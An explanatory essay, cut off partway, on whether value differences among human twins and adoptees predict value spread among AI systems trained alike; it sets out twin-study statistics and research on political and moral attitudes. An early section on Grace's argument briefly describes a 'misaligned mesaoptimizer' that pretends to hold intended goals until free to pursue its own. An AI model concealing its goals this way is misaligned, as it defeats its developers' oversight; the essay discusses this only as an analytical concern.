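# What differences in moral values among people raised alike suggest about differences among AI systems trained alike

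## The argument from human differences, and how they are measured

People who grow up in the same house often disagree about politics, religion and what they owe to strangers. For about a century, researchers have compared twins and other relatives to find out where differences between people come from. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have taken an interest in these differences because companies try to train particular values into AI systems, but the training is imperfect and nobody can predict how far the result will be from what was intended. Human upbringing is a roughly similar process, with billions of finished cases to study. The question is how different two learners' values can be if they receive similar formative signals.

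A value is a fairly stable priority that guides judgement and choice across situations. Researchers mostly measure values by questionnaire. Formative signals are the inputs that shape values: upbringing, schooling and culture for a person; training data, feedback and reward for an AI system. Value spread is how widely values differ among agents that received similar formative signals. Researchers express it as a variance (the average squared distance from the group's mean) or as a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the questionnaire scores).

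### Grace's inference

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace, makes the comparison explicitly. It lists gaps that Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, saw in the argument that superhuman AI would endanger human existence. One step in that argument holds that a system trained towards human goals will miss them by enough to be disastrous. Grace calls the size of the miss d and asks how big it is.

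Grace sees two things that increase d. Any training set is finite, so the function a system learns will fit the true one imperfectly. Training might also accidentally produce a "misaligned mesaoptimizer", a system that has its own goals, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. Such a system's values could be almost anything. If developers avoid producing one, though, she finds it plausible that d is very small.

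Grace gives her human evidence for this in one sentence. If people also learn their values largely by observing examples, then differences among people arise from a process similar to AI training, and one might expect the errors of AI systems to be of a similar size. She adds that developers could probably make AI training more accurate than human learning, since d shrinks as data grows. She argues separately that some divergence would be harmless. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), of which she is the main author, instead uses human variation as a reason to fear what AI might empower some people to do.

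The inference is short and cautious. It also needs a good deal to be true:

1. People get a large part of their values from examples, and not mainly from their genes or from an inborn sense of what feels good and bad.
2. AI systems get their values in a similar way, from signals at least as informative.
3. The people under comparison received similar signals.
4. The distance between one person and another is a fair guide to the distance between an AI system and its developers' intentions.
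5. The AI system is not faking.

Twins and adopted children matter so much here because the argument requires people who received similar signals. If two neighbours disagree about abortion because one had Catholic parents and the other did not, their disagreement is not evidence of inaccurate learning, since each may have learned exactly what their parents taught. Differences in values only begin to suggest that the learning process itself is inaccurate when people were taught much the same things.

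The step from how far people are from each other to how far they are from a target is easier to overlook. Ten kitchen scales from one factory can agree to the gram and all read 200 grams heavy. In statistical terms, the scales have low variance and high bias. For AI systems, variance is how far individual systems lie from the average one, and bias is how far that average lies from the values the developers intended. Grace's d includes both. We can learn only about variance from differences among siblings. To learn about bias, we would also have to know what values the parents wanted to instill and whether their children, on average, ended up with them.

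AI developers now do more than supply examples of the values they want. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, trains them with the help of a "constitution", a long document that sets out the values it wants and the reasons for them, though it warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) reports that training on a small set of chats in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma cut misaligned behaviour to zero in a quite different test, where the model had to handle a dilemma by using software tools on its own. Documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also improved the model's conduct, and the improvement lasted through later training by reward. Grace's picture of learning from examples alone therefore fits this training less well. The training is arguably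 closer to an upbringing, since parents also explain their reasons and tell stories.

### How a language model is trained

A language model receives its formative signals in stages. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these start out random. In pretraining, the developers run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of text but is generally not yet suited to any practical job.

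Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen dataset, such as demonstrations of the conduct they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The scores may depend on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. The reward function is whatever produces the scores, and the term also applies to whatever in a brain marks experience as good or bad and so drives learning.

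Current recipes combine many such stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained with four rounds of "mid-training" between pretraining and post-training, with each stage starting from the previous one's checkpoint, or saved parameters. Some of those models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. Moral content can enter at any stage, through the opinions of the people who wrote the text, the demonstrations, or the raters' preferences.

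A training run is one complete pass through a recipe. A number called the random seed fixes the run's random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data. With a different seed, the same recipe produces a somewhat different model. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) treat a model's architecture and training procedure as defining a probability distribution over possible models, from which each run draws one. Value spread among AI systems trained alike is then the spread of values across these draws.

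Researchers have to repeat the same training several times to see that spread. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Changing the seed ordinarily alters both the starting parameters and the data order, but *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also compares runs that differ in only one of the two. Researchers can't repeat a childhood this way. The nearest substitute is to study twins, but researchers don't control the influences on them and have to separate the effects by calculation.

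### Three shares of a variance

Suppose several thousand people answer a questionnaire that measures how much weight they give to tradition. Behaviour geneticists divide the variance in their scores into three shares, A, C and E, which add up to 1.

A is heritability, the share of a trait's variance in a given population associated with genetic differences. The letter stands for "additive", because the simple model assumes the effects of many genes just add up. The idea comes from farming. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), breeders in the 1930s wanted to know how far traits such as milk yield would respond to selection.

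C, for "common", is the share of variance due to the shared environment, meaning any influences that make people raised in one home more alike. These include the neighbourhood, and parents' convictions if they influence all the children in a similar way.

E is called the nonshared environment, but it covers all the variance left over between people who have the same genes and the same home. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability: Five Battles*, a primer by an AI alignment researcher, lists some of what it includes: a friend who introduces one twin to a job and a spouse, random noise in biological development, the few hundred new mutations that separate an average pair of identical twins, and a person's mood when filling in a form. E therefore mixes real differences between people with measurement error.

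To get from twins to these shares, researchers need two correlations. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score gives the other's exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that it gives no help at all. If each person's score is the sum of a genetic part, a home part and a leftover part, all independent of one another, then the correlation between two people equals the share of variance in the parts that they have in common. Identical twins (MZ, for monozygotic) have nearly all their DNA in common, and their home as well. Fraternal twins (DZ, for dizygotic) have the home in common but on average only half of the DNA that varies between people. Hence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets it out:

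rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtract the lower line from the upper one and the home drops out, which leaves rMZ − rDZ = A/2. Doubling both sides gives

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ).

Put that back into the equation for identical twins, and C = rMZ − 2(rMZ − rDZ), or

C = 2rDZ − rMZ.

The three shares add up to 1, and A and C together make rMZ, so

E = 1 − rMZ.

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on a hypothetical value and fraternal twins at 0.4, then A = 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, C = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and E = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the shared home had no effect, fraternal twins would be half as alike as identical twins and would correlate at 0.3. They correlate at 0.4, and the excess reflects the home they share. The encyclopedia's example is height, with illustrative correlations of 0.95 and 0.55, which yield A = 0.8, C = 0.15 and E = 0.05. Differences between identical twins who grow up together thus account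 for 5% of the variance in the height example, compared with 40% for the hypothetical value.

These equations are known as Falconer's formula, although the encyclopedia notes that the geneticist Douglas Falconer rejected it as inadequate because it ignores genes whose effects do not simply add up. Twin researchers today usually fit more elaborate statistical models, but the formulas still show where the numbers come from. Critics dispute several of the assumptions, including that identical and fraternal pairs grow up in equally similar surroundings.

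### From shares to spread

A share of variance is a poor guide to how different two people will seem, because variance is based on squared distances. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is a better measure.

If everyone grew up in the same home, C would vanish, leaving 1 − C of the variance and √(1 − C) of the standard deviation. With C = 0.2, the standard deviation would be √0.8, or 89%, of its original value. Removing a fifth of the variance would therefore narrow the spread of values by only about a tenth, and halving the spread would require removing three quarters of the variance. If everyone also had the same genes, only E would remain, and the standard deviation would be √0.4, or 63%, of the population's.

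The table gives these figures on a scale from 0 to 10, where the whole population has a standard deviation of 2. The typical gap is the root-mean-square difference between the two members of a pair.

| What the two people have in common | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Typical gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the population they come from | 1.0 | 100% | 2.8 |
| The home (adoptive siblings) | 0.8 | 89% | 2.5 |
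| The home and half the varying DNA (fraternal twins) | 0.6 | 77% | 2.2 |
| The home and nearly all DNA (identical twins) | 0.4 | 63% | 1.8 |

So identical twins from one home still differ by nearly two thirds as much as two strangers do. Part of that difference is noise in the questionnaire, which E includes. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, assume that the well-being scales they study have a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that a fifth of the variance in scores is random error. That is ordinary for a questionnaire, and if the invented value were measured as reliably, half of its E would be noise. Without the noise, E falls from 0.4 of the measured variance to 0.25 of the real variance, and the difference between identical twins falls from 63% to 50% of the difference between strangers.

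It is unclear which row of the table best matches AI systems. Two runs of one recipe share an architecture, a learning procedure and data, so they look rather like identical twins. Systems from two companies that train on much the same public text look more like children of different parents in one culture. People who quote the 89% or the 63% may therefore be making different comparisons, even though both figures come from the same study.

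### What the shares leave out

Each share is a ratio that holds only for the population in which it was measured. Adding a source of variance shrinks every other share, even if the other sources contribute as much variance as before. Røysamb and colleagues show this with a simulation. Twin studies of well-being within single countries find a heritability of about 0.38 and little or no effect of shared environment. Yet average life evaluation differs greatly between countries, from about 2.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland on a scale from 0 to 10. To reconcile the two findings, the researchers simulated 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal twin pairs in each of 157 countries, using each country's real average and spread and setting C, the shared-environment share, to zero within every country. They then pooled the pairs from all the countries.

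In the pooled data, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for identical twins and from 0.19 to 0.34 for fraternal twins. The formulas now gave a shared environment of 19%, and heritability fell to 31%. Other versions of the simulation put the shared environment between 16% and 23%. The estimates changed even though the simulated twins' homes and genes did not. Twins share a country, which makes them more alike than two people drawn at random from a sample that spans several countries. Røysamb and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, and it follows almost automatically from the national averages. But it shows how a study inside one country can find no effect of the shared environment even when the country itself has a large effect.

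The percentages in the table need the same care. "63% of the population's spread" is a smaller amount in a population that mostly agrees than in one that does not. Comparing the spread among humans with the spread among AI systems requires measuring both in absolute units, on the same questions. A heritability or a value of C is not such a measurement.

Shares of variance also don't show what produced a trait in any one person, so a heritability of 0.4 for honesty does not mean that genes produced 40% of someone's honesty. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that splitting up the variance does not separate the causes at all, because the effect of a gene may depend on the environment and the effect of an environment may depend on the genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology now agree that heritability is misleading about genetic causes,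 though a few dissent.

The other omission bears more directly on moral values. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of fingers. Genes guide the development of the hand, and nearly everyone has five fingers on each. Much of the variation in that number comes from accidents with power tools, so a study of the variation would attribute much of it to accidents. Anyone who took that result as an explanation of where fingers come from would be badly wrong.

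The effect of teaching can be hidden in the same way. Nearly every home teaches children not to kill people, and nearly all adults would give the same answer if asked whether killing is acceptable. There is hardly any variance to divide, so C for that value will be close to zero in absolute terms, even if every one of them learned it from their parents. Byrnes makes the general point that an influence that reaches virtually everybody in a population, or virtually nobody, can be very powerful while C stays near zero. C can also depend heavily on who is sampled. Among twins in a town where everyone speaks Portuguese, upbringing completely determines native language, but there is no variance in it. If twins from a town in Japan are added to the sample, C for native language rises to almost 1.

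Twin studies therefore leave out most of what people agree on, because they compare twins with compatriots, who already share a great many values. If upbringing produced that agreement, Grace's case is stronger than a low value of C would suggest, because learning from examples gives nearly everyone similar values and twin studies measure only the remaining differences. But the agreement may instead come from biology. Human genomes are more than 99% identical, and people inherit brains to which pain is bad and company is mostly welcome. Even a very precise twin correlation couldn't show which explanation is right, since an aversion that every human is born with adds no variance to A, and a lesson that every home teaches adds none to C. An AI system receives the lessons, as text and feedback, without the biological inheritance. If that inheritance is much of the reason people's values are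 so similar, the spread among people is too small to serve as a forecast for AI systems.

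## Twins: political attitudes, personal values and moral foundations

Most of the twin evidence on adult values is about politics. Researchers asked Australian twins about divorce and the death penalty in the early 1980s, but nobody published a direct test of whether genes influence moral foundations until 2016. The political studies are also much larger, so they give the most reliable estimates.

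### Political attitudes

Twin studies of political attitudes usually use a conservatism scale that the psychologists Wilson and Patterson published in 1968. Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, explain that the two distrusted long, complicated questions and instead used catch-phrases such as "Living together", to which people answer yes, no or "?". Wilson and Patterson hoped to capture a person's emotional reaction to each subject, because they thought such reactions influenced conservative attitudes most.

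Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, brought this research to political science, where scholars had long argued about whether childhood or later events shape opinions and had mostly ignored genes. They compared identical and fraternal twins' answers to 28 items, using data from several thousand American pairs, many of them in Virginia. They left out brother–sister pairs because sex differences would have made fraternal twins look less alike. They also gave each person a conservatism score by adding 1 for each conservative answer and subtracting 1 for each liberal one. The table gives some of their results, with heritability (A), shared environment (C) and nonshared environment (E) calculated by Falconer's formulas.

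| Item | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism index | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Average of the 28 items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Living together | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gay rights | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
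| Property tax | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Pacifism | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| Party affiliation (not one of the 28) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

A real share of variance can't be negative. The formula gives a negative C for pacifism because fraternal twins were less than half as alike as identical twins. This can happen by chance or because the effects of some genes don't simply add up.

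The correlations also show how far apart twins are compared with strangers. If the variance in a population is V, the difference between two strangers has a variance of 2V, and the difference between two people whose scores correlate at r has a variance of 2V(1 − r). The typical gap within a pair is therefore √(1 − r) times the typical gap between strangers. On the conservatism index, this is 75% for fraternal twins and 59% for identical twins. For a single item with an average correlation, the figures are 83% and 73%.

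So two sisters of the same age raised in the same home are, on average, three quarters as far apart politically as two strangers from the same sample. If everyone had been raised in the same home, the spread of the index would be only 12% narrower, since √(1 − 0.22) is 0.88.

The shared environment explains more of the variation in views on abortion, living together and gay rights than in responses to any other item. These are also three of only four items for which it explains more than genes do, the fourth being people's reaction to the word "Liberals". It explains almost none of the variation in views on property tax, pacifism and the military draft. Sexual morality is the most plainly moral subject on the list, so the average across all 28 items probably understates how much a home influences moral convictions. Even so, 78% of the variation in views on abortion would remain if everyone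 had grown up in equal homes.

Party affiliation reverses the usual pattern, with low heritability and a large shared environment effect. Alford and colleagues had expected this because research on religion shows that people's denomination depends mostly on upbringing, while genes have more influence on how devout they are. But for the same twins' reactions to the words "Republicans" and "Democrats", the average heritability was 0.31 and the shared environment 0.17, much as for other attitudes. Parents seem to pass on party affiliation more reliably than the reactions that usually go with it.

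Across twelve comparable items, heritability averaged 0.32 among American twins and 0.31 among Australian twins. But the estimate for socialism was 0.35 in America and 0.14 in Australia, and the estimate for immigration was 0.32 in America and 0.07 in Australia. The Australian question asked about "nonwhite immigration", and "socialism" was closer to a party label in Australia, so twins in the two countries may have been reacting to different things.

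The largest analysis, by the political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues in 2014, pooled more than 12,000 twin pairs from nine studies over four decades. ScienceNordic lists the countries as Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. Schwabe and colleagues give the weighted average shares of variance as 0.40 for genes, 0.18 for the shared environment and 0.42 for the nonshared environment. By these figures, identical twins differ 65% as much as strangers do. Hatemi's team also searched the genome for variants associated with ideology and found none that passed the usual statistical threshold. One would expect this if thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, though Schwabe and colleagues suspect that the mixture of questionnaires also made variants harder to detect.

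### Twins raised apart

When identical twins grow up in unrelated homes, their correlation reflects only A, not C. The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart used the same 28 items and estimated heritability at 0.56, as Schwabe and colleagues report. On that figure, identical twins from different homes are 66% as far apart as strangers, compared with 59% for the American twins who grew up together. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and separated twins are rare, but it fits the view that sharing a home brings people only a little closer politically.

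Bownds (2014) describes another study of twins raised in different homes, in which researchers measured right-wing authoritarianism, conservatism and religiousness on separate scales. They were testing Koenig and Bouchard's suggestion that all three reflect one underlying tendency to obey traditional authorities. The three behaved like a single heritable trait. Neuroscience News' *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* describes a Finnish study with a similar aim, in which Karinen and colleagues surveyed 8,118 twins and traced moral views of recreational drugs and openness to casual sex partly to the same genes.

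If that is right, counting disagreements exaggerates how different two siblings are. A brother and sister who disagree about church, drugs, sex before marriage and the police may have only one underlying difference, their attitude to traditional authority.

### Personal values

Psychologists who study personal values ask about general aims instead of policies. Many use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges values along two dimensions: self-transcendence (the welfare of others) versus self-enhancement (one's own success and power), and openness to change versus conservation (tradition, conformity and security). *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), by Twito and Knafo-Noam, reviews all the published twin studies of values and sorts their results into this scheme. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most of the studies, which points to some genetic influence.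 Twito and Knafo-Noam also note that little research has examined where values come from.

The results for concern about others look much like those for politics. Alford and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Rushton, Littlefield and Lumsden that attributed about half of the variance in altruism to genes and none to the family environment. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* reports a heritability of 0.45 for the general tendency to react strongly to unfairness, based on 610 pairs of Norwegian twins.

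### The dispute over moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgement rests on at least five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its supporters think that evolution built these concerns into the mind and that experience then develops them differently in different people. They measure the concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgements and how much they agree with certain moral statements.

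If moral foundations are stable dispositions that explain politics, they should be at least partly heritable and should not change much from year to year. Kevin Smith, John Alford, John Hibbing, Nicholas Martin and Peter Hatemi tested both predictions on Australian twins who answered surveys around 2008 and 2010. They found little evidence of heritability. People's scores also changed substantially between the two surveys, and these changes were poor predictors of changes in their political attitudes. Several of these researchers had spent years arguing that political attitudes are heritable, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against genetic explanations.

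Haidt, who helped develop the theory and the questionnaire, published his objections in *Are moral foundations heritable?* in April 2016. He had reviewed an earlier version of the researchers' paper in 2014. He praised its reasoning but thought its measurements were too poor to support any conclusion about the theory. The researchers' first survey had only ten items, two for each foundation, and three of the ten were among the worst of the 40 that Haidt's group had originally tested. The recommended questionnaire has 30 items, and the shortest version the group endorses has 20.

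To show how much using fewer items mattered, Haidt analyzed the answers of 28,596 people who had completed all 40 items. He calculated each scale's alpha, a measure of reliability that depends on how closely the scale's items agree. Alpha averaged 0.74 with six items per foundation, 0.71 with four and 0.53 with the two that the twins had answered. The scales' average correlation with political ideology fell from 0.45 with six items to 0.29 with two.

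Because random error counts as nonshared environment, it shrinks the other two shares. If R is the reliability, the shares of the real variance are

A(real) = A/R

C(real) = C/R

E(real) = 1 − (A + C)/R.

If the real heritability of a foundation is 0.40 and the measure's reliability is 0.53, the estimated heritability will be about 0.21, which a study with a modest number of twins may not be able to distinguish from zero. Low reliability also lowers estimates of stability, because the highest correlation one can expect between two imperfect measurements is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliability was 0.53 in the first survey and 0.71 in the second, which used a better questionnaire, so a foundation that had not changed at all would still correlate with itself at only about 0.61.

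Two people with exactly the same loyalties would correlate at 0.53 on the two-item scales and appear 68% as far apart as strangers. Anyone who took that figure at face value would conclude that people learn values very inaccurately, even though the short questionnaire caused all of the difference.

Smith and colleagues defended their two-item scales by showing that they correlated with longer ones at between 0.73 and 0.88. Haidt replied that the short scales were part of the long ones, so the two were bound to correlate. He generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of the first two correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four, about the same as the lowest figure Smith and colleagues had reported.

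He also criticised the items themselves. All ten asked how relevant something is to deciding right and wrong, and some people give high ratings to every question of that kind. That makes the answers look consistent even if the items don't measure a particular foundation. Later work supports him. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed the answers of 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better once it allowed for the two kinds of question.

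Still, Haidt's objection does not establish that moral foundations are heritable. Unreliable scales shrink a heritability of 0.40 to 0.21, not to zero, and the scales in the second survey were nearly as reliable as the full questionnaire. Haidt was more confident that the study could show nothing about stability than that it could show nothing about heritability. He also argued that almost every aspect of personality is heritable to some degree, so the study was more likely to have measured moral foundations badly than to have found a rare exception. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it is not evidence about the five foundations themselves.

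Two of the original critics, Smith and Hatemi, then tried a different instrument in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020). They used moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save several. Researchers usually use such dilemmas to study how quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning. This time Smith and Hatemi found consistent evidence of heritability. Some moral judgements evidently depend partly on genes, but whether a study detects this depends on the questions researchers use.

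Zakharin and Bates (2022) returned to moral foundations with two twin studies totalling 2,020 participants. Their model uses what several scales have in common to estimate a latent factor, a trait that isn't observed directly but influences the answers to all of them. It then divides the variance of that factor, rather than that of each scale, into A, C and E. Random error in one scale is unrelated to the error in another, so it stays out of the factor. They found significant heritability for two broad factors, "individualising" (care and fairness) and "binding" (loyalty, authority and purity).

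This removes the error that worried Haidt, but it also changes what is measured. A latent factor leaves out anything specific to a single scale, including real differences between people. Identical twins could have the same general concern for the group and still disagree about whether loyalty to a family matters more than obedience to the law. They would then differ less on the factor than in the judgements they make.

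The questionnaire may not measure five separate things. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates found that five-factor models fitted the answers poorly in samples totalling 11,496 people, so they built another model that fitted well.

German researchers, who also corrected for measurement error, got a more complicated result from 102 identical and 171 fraternal twin pairs. The table gives the main shares they reported for each foundation and omits small remainders. The last column gives the gap between identical twins that those shares imply, as a percentage of the gap between strangers.

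| Foundation | Genes | Shared environment | Nonshared environment | Identical twins' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 76% | – | 21% | 46% |
| Fairness | 44% | – | 50% | 71% |
| Loyalty | – | 26% | 62% | 79% |
| Authority | – | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Purity | 22% | 33% | 45% | 67% |

According to these figures, the home influences how much people care about loyalty, authority and purity. Making everyone's home the same would narrow the spread in each by 14% to 18%, but would hardly change the spread in care or fairness. This makes sense if families differ more in what they teach about church and obedience than in whether they teach children to be kind.

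The figures for authority, however, are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The study of twins raised apart traced obedience to traditional authority to a heritable trait, and Zakharin and Bates found that binding concerns in general were heritable, but in the German data genes account for almost none of the variance in respect for authority. Chance may explain the difference. With 102 identical and 171 fraternal pairs and correlations of ordinary size, a heritability estimate from Falconer's formula has a standard error of about 0.2, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a real value of nearly 0.4. The American political data come from thousands of pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 0.05. The German result is a good reason not to assume that the home has no influence on moral concerns, but its individual percentages are not very reliable.

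### Utilitarian judgement

In a more recent study, Timothy Bates, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, examined moral principles directly, using the answers of 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that does most for overall well-being, whereas followers of Kant think that some duties hold whatever the consequences. The scale measures impartial beneficence, which is the commitment to everyone's well-being without favouring one's own family or group, and instrumental harm, which is the willingness to hurt or coerce people for a greater good.

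Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, reports heritabilities of 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for the overall score. Bates found minimal evidence that growing up in the same household had any effect. If the shared environment had no effect, identical twins would be 65% as far apart as strangers on impartial beneficence and 76% as far apart on instrumental harm. Part of that distance will again be error in the questionnaire.

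The genetic influences on the two were also largely separate, so genes that incline a person to care about strangers mostly don't make them more willing to sacrifice one stranger for the sake of others. Two people can therefore have the same overall score but behave very differently in an emergency.

### How much of the gap is error

The conservatism scale is more reliable than the short moral scales, but estimates of its reliability vary. Schwabe and colleagues cite 0.94 for the original scale and 0.81 for a 27-item version. Correcting the American index for measurement error with a reliability of 0.94 lowers the share of variance due to nonshared environment from 0.35 to 0.31, which puts identical twins 56% as far apart as strangers. With a reliability of 0.81, the share falls to 0.20, and the twins are 44% as far apart as strangers.

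Even these corrections may be incomplete. Alpha and similar measures depend on agreement between answers given at one sitting, so they miss any change in mood or circumstance that affects all of a person's answers that day. A "?" may also mean indifference, reluctance to answer or not knowing what "busing" means. Most researchers have scored it as halfway between yes and no, which treats all of these as moderate opinions.

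Combining items removes much of this noise. The nonshared share was 0.53 for the average item but 0.35 for the index, because accidents that affect one answer tend to cancel out across 28 items. But some of what cancels is real disagreement, since twins with the same general outlook may hold different and quite settled views on nuclear power. Twins are 59% as far apart as strangers if we are interested in their general outlook, and 73% if we are interested in what they think about a particular subject.

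### The assumptions behind the method

Several assumptions of the twin method are false to some degree. They bias the estimates in different directions, as the table shows.

| If, in reality… | Heritability comes out | Shared environment comes out | Nonshared environment comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical twins have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins | too high | too low | too low |
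| parents resemble each other in the relevant genes | too low | too high | about right |
| parents pass on both genes and a home that reinforces them | about right | too high | about right |
| twins share influences that other siblings do not | about right | too high for ordinary siblings | too low for ordinary siblings |
| answers contain random error | too low | too low | too high |

The oldest objection is that identical twins may have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. Their parents may dress them alike and treat them as a unit, and they may spend more time together as adults. If this adds x to their correlation, the heritability estimate is too high by 2x, because the formula doubles the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations, and the shared environment estimate is too low by x. If x were 0.05, the heritability of the American conservatism index would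 be 0.33 instead of 0.43, and the shared environment 0.27 instead of 0.22. For genes to have no influence, more similar surroundings would have to explain the whole gap between the correlations of 0.65 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins.

Alford and colleagues offer several replies. Parents often mistake fraternal twins for identical ones, but among pairs whose parents believe they are identical, those who really are identical are still more alike. How often twins see each other has a slight negative correlation with how similar their attitudes are. The differences between identical and fraternal pairs are much the same when twins are raised apart. Identical twins who grow up together may deliberately try to be different, which would bias heritability estimates downwards. Finally, if the method exaggerated the influence of genes on everything, it should have done so for party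 affiliation, but the heritability estimate there was only 0.14.

The evidence from mistaken parents only rules out effects of what parents believe. Identical twins look the same and often have similar temperaments, and teachers and friends may respond to that even if everyone believes the twins are fraternal. The argument from party affiliation has a similar gap, since being treated alike could make twins similar in temperament without making them support the same party. Critics also point to the unusually strong attachment between identical twins, and to cases in which twins confuse their identities. A team of political scientists tested the assumption in 2012 and upheld it, but critics objected that the team had not adequately measured how similar the twins' surroundings were.

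Studies of other relatives give some independent support. Hatemi and colleagues extended the analysis of political beliefs from twins to their wider families and concluded that it was "increasingly difficult to deny" that genes play a role, however indirect.

People tend to marry people who agree with them, which biases the results the other way. In the Virginia data, spouses' answers correlated at 0.41 on average, from 0.26 on censorship to 0.64 on school prayer. If this agreement reflects similar genes, fraternal twins share more than the usual half of their genetic variants. That makes them more alike, which raises the formula's estimate of the effect of their shared home. This may explain some of the large shared-environment estimates for moral and religious questions. But spouses also persuade each other over the years, and agreement that develops that way does not affect their children's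 genes.

When Alford and colleagues adjusted for how much parents agreed with each other, the heritability of conservatism rose from 0.43 to 0.53 and the shared environment fell from 0.22 to 0.11. They used the adjusted figures to conclude that genes account for about half of the variance and the shared environment for only 11%. But only 304 twin pairs had parents who both answered the questions, compared with about 3,500 pairs in the original calculation. With so few pairs, the heritability estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so a rise of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

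Genes and home environment can also be correlated. Parents who value obedience, for example, may pass on genes that incline a child to conform and also run a strict household. Researchers call this a passive gene–environment correlation. It makes both kinds of twins more alike, so the twin formulas count it as shared environment. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, could look for it because they had data on twins, parents and other siblings from 1,440 German families. According to PsyPost, the correlation affected authoritarianism but had almost no effect on the preference for some groups to dominate others, which depended heavily on individual experiences outside the home. The effect of upbringing apparently depends on the value being measured, even in the same families.

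Data on other siblings also reveal influences that only twins share, such as being in the same year at school and often having the same friends. *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families* makes this point about educational attainment. Fraternal twins have no more genes in common than ordinary siblings do, so if they are more alike, something about being twins must be responsible. Estimates of C in twin studies may therefore exaggerate how much parents make their children alike, and ordinary siblings may differ more than fraternal twins do.

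Most of these corrections move variance between genes and the home. They matter a great deal for explaining why people hold their values, but much less for estimating how far apart twins are, because that distance follows from the correlation between the twins' answers, whatever its causes. If x were 0.05 in the earlier example, identical twins whose surroundings were only as similar as those of fraternal twins would be 63% as far apart as strangers, instead of 59%. Measurement error affects this distance much more, and is the easiest problem to fix, with longer questionnaires and repeated surveys.

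A single percentage for everyone may be misleading, because some people's genes may make them more responsive to their surroundings than others. Alford and colleagues suggest that genes may affect how flexible an attitude is, so that one person thinks abortion is always wrong and another thinks it depends on the circumstances. Schwabe and colleagues built a model to test whether the variance due to environment rises or falls with a person's genetic disposition. If it does, some pairs of identical twins will end up with nearly the same values even in different environments, while other pairs will come to differ widely.

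## Adopted children and the values of the parents who raised them

Unlike twin studies, which compare children with each other, adoption studies can compare children with the people who raised them. This comes closer to Grace's question of how far a trained system ends up from its target. The comparison treats the parents' own values as the target, which is only roughly right because some parents would rather have a child who thinks for herself than one who agrees with them.

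Adoption also separates upbringing from genes. A devout mother and her devout daughter may be alike because they went to church together, or because the daughter inherited whatever makes her mother devout. If the daughter is adopted, and the agency didn't choose her new parents to match her birth family, inheritance can't explain the resemblance, according to Monograph Matters, a website about research on child development. Any resemblance must then come from the environment. Besides what parents teach, that includes the town they share with their children, the sermons they all hear, and the children's own influence, since children sometimes change their parents' minds.

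A comparison with ordinary families then gives an estimate of heritability. A parent and a biological child share half of the DNA that varies between people. Call the resemblance that comes from living together p. In the simplest model,

r(biological) = A/2 + p

r(adoptive) = p

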